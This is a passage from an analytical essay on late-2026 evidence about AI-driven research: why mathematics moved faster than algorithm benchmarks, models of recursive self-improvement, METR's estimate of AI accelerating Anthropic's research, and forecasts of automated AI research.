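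The lack of a speedup in improving algorithms is harder to explain. A computer can score a chess program or a compression program automatically, so this work should have sped up if good feedback were the main requirement. METR also found this surprising, especially since TTT-Discover had improved on several records at little cost.

Some of the flat lines are weak evidence. The Gurobi series ends in 2025, before the date when METR was looking for a change. The compression record may have stood because few people were trying to beat it. Stockfish's score is automatic but noisy. One rating point changes the expected result of a game by about 0.0014 points, so if results have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, distinguishing a gain of one rating point from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 240,000 games. Real improvements, such as the 48 millionths that TTT-Discover gained on Erdős's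 constant, can also be too small to change a slope.

A discovery about algorithms doesn't always make practical programs faster. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new method for 3-SAT will never outperform the one that practical programs already use. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes only very large matrices, so it too could fall without making ordinary calculations faster. METR grouped the exponent with practical measures such as Gurobi's speed, but the change in it came from a theorem.

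Another possible reason is that people had already used automatic scores to find many of the easy improvements in some fields. Programmers, for example, have spent years testing changes to the chess program Stockfish against its score. In mathematics, people could check proofs long before AI, but only a few experts could propose them. AI may therefore help most where good proposals were scarce and easy to check. This would explain the difference between mathematics and chess programs, though it cannot be tested with METR's data.

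### Other reasons why some fields moved first

METR suggests that spending on AI may explain part of the pattern. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of a model to find and fix vulnerabilities. Quanta Magazine reports that in September OpenAI used 10,000 agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

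But spending cannot be the whole explanation. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm would cost $700, although this excludes failed attempts and training the model. Companies also spend more where they expect to succeed, and good feedback is one reason to expect success. A fair test would be to give the same model the same budget in several fields.

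METR also suggests that some kinds of research are harder for models. That is probably true, but it explains little unless someone can measure the difficulty beforehand. Experts have found this hard, and Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Feedback quality is a more useful explanation because it is easier to assess in advance, though it doesn't fit every case.

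Secrecy could hide progress in algorithms, because a company may profit from keeping a faster one to itself. By contrast, vulnerabilities usually become public once there is a fix, and a laboratory that solves a famous problem has a strong incentive to announce it. Secrecy might explain a lack of published progress in commercial software, but not in Stockfish, which is developed in public.

Data quality does not explain the difference well either. Poor records tend to hide an acceleration, but Stockfish and Gurobi have better records than most of mathematics, and their comparisons all use the same machine. The weak records in mathematics may instead have led METR to underestimate progress there. Only one Millennium Prize Problem had been solved by August, and METR considered the list too sparse to judge. Two more were solved within the next three months.

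METR also mentions differences in training. Mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning because a program can check many of the answers. Good feedback may therefore matter mostly during training, and less while a model works on an open problem. This would fit the 3-SAT result, where running the method could not have guided the search. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a field that has exact checks but in which models have had little training. The TIS-100 puzzles come fairly close because their programming language is obscure. Models still found new best solutions to some of them, but their general training in programming must have helped.

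The record also reflects which problems people gave to models. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result drew on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports allegations about the proof's origins, all of which OpenAI denied. But choosing a problem does not always take expertise. Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis began when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the full problem.

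### Solving problems and posing them

People had posed the four problems before the models solved them. A well-posed problem specifies what would count as an answer, and Lean can confirm that a proof answers exactly that question. A model that poses its own questions must also judge which ones are worth answering, and no proof checker can make that judgment. The 819,000 theorems and lemmas in Alpöge's library are all true, but most matter mainly because they lead to a handful of final results.

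Finding out whether a question is important can take far longer than finding out whether an answer is right. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, Riemann says that he set aside the search for a proof "after some fleeting vain attempts" because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. Over the following century and a half, mathematicians learned how much the question mattered as they connected it to other problems. Thousands of published results now assume that the hypothesis is true.

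People still do much of the work of deciding what matters after a model has solved a problem. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes OpenAI's October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results.

If models keep getting better at solving problems, good questions could become scarcer than answers. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that about 99% of current questions in mathematics would be solved by the end of 2026. OpenAI's success rate of under 10% in October suggests he was much too optimistic. METR's lists include only answers to questions that people have already asked, so they can't show whether models are also getting better at posing questions.

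## Whether AI discoveries are improving AI itself

People have already asked how to build a better AI model. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would do little to answer that question, but a faster training method could lead to a more capable model. If that model then found still larger improvements, progress could speed up with no extra human effort. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

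AI can help to improve AI for years without setting off a runaway process. A runaway process requires discoveries that make the next model better at finding improvements, not just cheaper or more useful. Suppose one discovery raises a model's research ability by 10 points, and each gain leads to another half as large. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20 points. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the one before, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing.

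Chen and colleagues found in their survey of recursive self-improvement that nearly all of 1,250 recent papers study a more modest process, in which a system improves against a fixed check and people audit the results. Improvement was strongest where the check was a formal verifier and weakest where a model assessed itself, which is consistent with the way improvement levels off in closed loops.

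### Quick tests and slow ones

AI research has both very good and very poor feedback. A program can time a kernel in seconds. A small training run can give a result in five minutes, so one processor can test 288 changes a day. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one. If that takes two months, a company that tests one change per run can test about six a year. Researchers therefore test changes on models of intermediate size and predict the effect on the large model, and the predictions are sometimes wrong.

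In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) expect agents to do best where tests are cheap, as in improving prompts and scaffolds. They expect less from agents in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training on text, because testing whether a change works at scale is so expensive.

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI itself came on a problem where results could be tested quickly. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, quoted by METR, AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% means that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's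 worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped to improve itself. But a 1% saving allows only about 1% more training, which is unlikely to make the next Gemini noticeably better at writing kernels. OpenAI has reported a larger gain from GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. The work made text generation over 15% more efficient, which could help research more directly because agents can try more ideas for the same money.

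### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare the possible improvements to a program to apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower apples. People pick more slowly but can reach them all. Let λ be the share of apples within the agents' reach, r_A and r_H the rates at which agents and people find apples, and x_A and x_H the amounts spent on each. The share of apples still on the tree is

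λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term is the low apples, which both agents and people pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them at a rate of 5, while people have a rate of 1. A company should start with agents, because they find more for the same money. As the low apples run out, the return on agents falls, and it equals the return on people when

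x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = (1/5) × ln 6 ≈ 0.36.

By then the agents have picked five sixths of the low apples and none of the high ones, which leaves 0.6/6 + 0.4 = 0.5, or half the apples. Spending the same money on people would have left 70%, so the agents were well worth using. But if the company spends another 0.36, agents would leave 42% of the apples and people would leave 35%. Someone who compared only the first results would greatly overestimate what the agents could do in the long run.

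A more capable agent starts the process again. If the apples are spread evenly by height and the next generation of agents can reach 80% of the tree, it will reduce the share of apples left from 50% to 25% before people again become the better investment. The model predicts a jump with each generation of agents, whereas older economic models of automated research predict a lasting rise in research speed. If new agents appear every few weeks, the jumps may look like smooth growth.

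Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem as much as an expert could in a week to a month. Running the same agent twice would not double that progress, because the first run would already have found most of the improvements the second could find.

To model self-improvement, they let the agents' reach depend on the apples that people and agents have already picked. Above some minimum, each extra apple raises the next generation's reach by β. Let f(λ) be the density of apples at the top of the agents' current reach. A small rise in reach exposes f(λ) times as many new apples, and picking those raises the next reach by β times that amount. With agents working alone, improvement sustains itself when

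f(λ)β > 1.

The left-hand side is the ratio of each gain to the previous one, as in the example with 10 points, and it can change along the way. If β is 1.2 and the density is 1, the gains grow, but if the apples are only half as dense higher up, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the gains die out. If people have already picked half of the apples at that height, β has to be twice as large to compensate.

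Cunningham and Shetty describe this second part as a proof of concept. The whole model assumes that finding one apple doesn't help anyone find another, although a new idea often suggests more. It also leaves out the help that agents give to human researchers and the shortage of computing power for experiments. Because it defines a low apple as whatever an agent can reach, nobody can tell how many there are until the agents have tried, so the model is better at explaining a slowdown than at predicting one.

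### Shallow improvements and deep ones

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much an agent working alone could improve the training of a small language model. The program, autoresearch, gave the agent one processor and about five minutes per training run. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried roughly 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20. Together, those changes reduced the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%, an average of a little over half a percent each.

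Some of these gains may have been luck. If 700 useless changes each had a 2.3% chance of looking good, about 16 would look good by chance. The changes the agent kept also included a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and a better result from a new seed is probably chance. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole 11%. Karpathy said the changes were real, added up, and were ones he had not found by hand, but were not yet groundbreaking research. Most of the changes adjusted existing settings.

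The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, provides evidence over a longer period. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. They credited AI systems with help on four of these records, and METR counted five such contributions by August. One of the four made training about 1.2% faster by replacing slow loops with calls to a faster library, and another made it about 0.9% faster by merging two operations on the processor.

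The best comparison is with Muon, which a person developed while working on the contest in October 2024. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its internal numbers. It treats the adjustments to each layer as a matrix and evens them out so that a few directions do not dominate. Muon cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. On a scale where every halving of the time counts equally, it accounts for about 7% of the contest's progress, and those two AI records together account for about 0.6%. However, Muon came early, when there was more left to gain.

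Companies have also used Muon outside the contest to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A faster library call helps only the program that contains the slow loop, and the best value of a setting often depends on the size of the model. A deep improvement like Muon is therefore more likely than either of these to pass the slow test at full scale.

A large gain can come from a shallow change. In AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, an agent got one of the largest speedups, 142 times, by replacing plain Python with a standard library. People make shallow improvements too. One nanoGPT record came mainly from installing a newer version of the software that runs the training, which saved 8%.

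METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who concluded from how little agents had achieved in the contest that people had "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". This evidence is mostly from before the autumn of 2026, when models found deep new methods for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication. Those methods show that agents can now make some of the harder discoveries, at least in mathematics. But neither method necessarily makes training faster, since both beat older methods only on enormous problems.

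### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Public contests show little about how much AI speeds up research inside companies. The Next Web reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025. Anthropic says its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, as of September, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

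None of these figures measures progress directly. If a researcher used to spend half their time writing code and now spends none, research goes at most twice as fast, however much code the model writes. In the discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about the code figure, one reader reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. The same arithmetic limits the 26% figure. If those tasks had taken up 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, a speedup of only about 1.35 times. Claude also helps with the other tasks, so the real effect could be larger.

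Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to measure how fast the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

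The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index's growth rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Benchmarks have clear answers, so the index may miss slower progress on open-ended work.

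If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Suppose that growth in computing and better algorithms used to contribute one unit of progress each per year. To raise the total from two units to four without more computing, algorithms must contribute three. Now suppose that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, so that it grows with

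√(labour × computing).

Tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

The agreement between these two numbers offers limited reassurance. The first depends heavily on the assumed formula. The second comes from a survey, and METR (2026) had warned in May that a similar survey at Anthropic provided little evidence because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions and people's difficulty judging their own speedup.

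*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns. This finding is compatible with the apple-picking model, in which agents soon stall, because Anthropic kept producing new AI models during the year and a series of jumps can look like steady progress. A clearer test would keep one AI model fixed and measure whether more spending on it continued to bring improvements. Some evidence of this kind comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which older agents progressed faster than people at first and then fell behind. TasteVal provides similar evidence, since AI models' speed at matching experts has improved much faster than their ability to surpass them.

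### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same number. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

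In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timeline was the shortest in the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

The November forecast combines several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
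| Recent progress in models' research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| The share of research automated at Anthropic keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speedup keep rising | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because they rely largely on recent figures from one company. The February date is the weakest. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speedup leaves a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the runs must match both that speedup and one of 1.2 in May.

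Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil does not think AI is weak or about to stall, and for 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

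Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely a software-only singularity is. In that scenario, the amount of computing and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses them so much more efficiently that each improvement leads quickly to the next. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it ran out, and might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect this, and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

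METR's result of a year at double speed shows that AI helps with AI research, but it is compatible with gains that either grow or gradually shrink. Anthropic's training compute was still growing during that year, so its record cannot show what would happen if compute stayed fixed. In Cotra's formula, with fixed compute, making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast takes 100 times the labour, and making it 100 times as fast takes 10,000 times the labour. If every new idea needs a certain amount of compute for experiments, extra labour will add nothing once all the processors are busy.

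Kokotajlo expects fully automated research to remove many of the present limits. For example, current models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and he thinks this weakness would disappear fairly quickly as progress sped up. That is possible, since a way to learn from less data would be a discovery about algorithms. But it might be a deep one, of a kind that agents have rarely made in public AI research, and researchers would have to check that it worked at full scale. Erdil's forecast of how long the loop could run seems better supported, while the evidence that AI is already speeding up research favours Kokotajlo more than it did in the summer. They agreed that even the lower probability is high enough that governments need a plan.

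### What laboratories keep to themselves

Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret, including cheaper ways to train models. Anthropic calls these compute multipliers, because they have the same effect as having more computing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company says that their effects accumulate and that Claude will be able to discover them entirely by itself. But outsiders have no list of these discoveries, so they cannot tell whether agents are finding new optimisers like Muon or only adjusting settings.

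Secrecy also affects the evidence for the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because METR saw that evidence, its conclusions deserve more weight than the public benchmark scores alone would justify, but outsiders cannot check how much more.

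Public and private statements can also differ. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

The public contests may also understate what agents can do because contestants who use Claude Fable 5 may get less help from it than Anthropic's staff do. In documentation quoted by METR, Anthropic says it limits the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Some contestants may also use AI without saying so, which METR thinks could explain part of the steady progress on nanoGPT since September 2025.

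But secrecy can hide failures too. Karpathy reported that about 680 of 700 changes did not help, whereas companies mostly announce those that helped. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders would also need to know how many of the agents' findings still worked at full scale, and whether that number rose from one model to the next.
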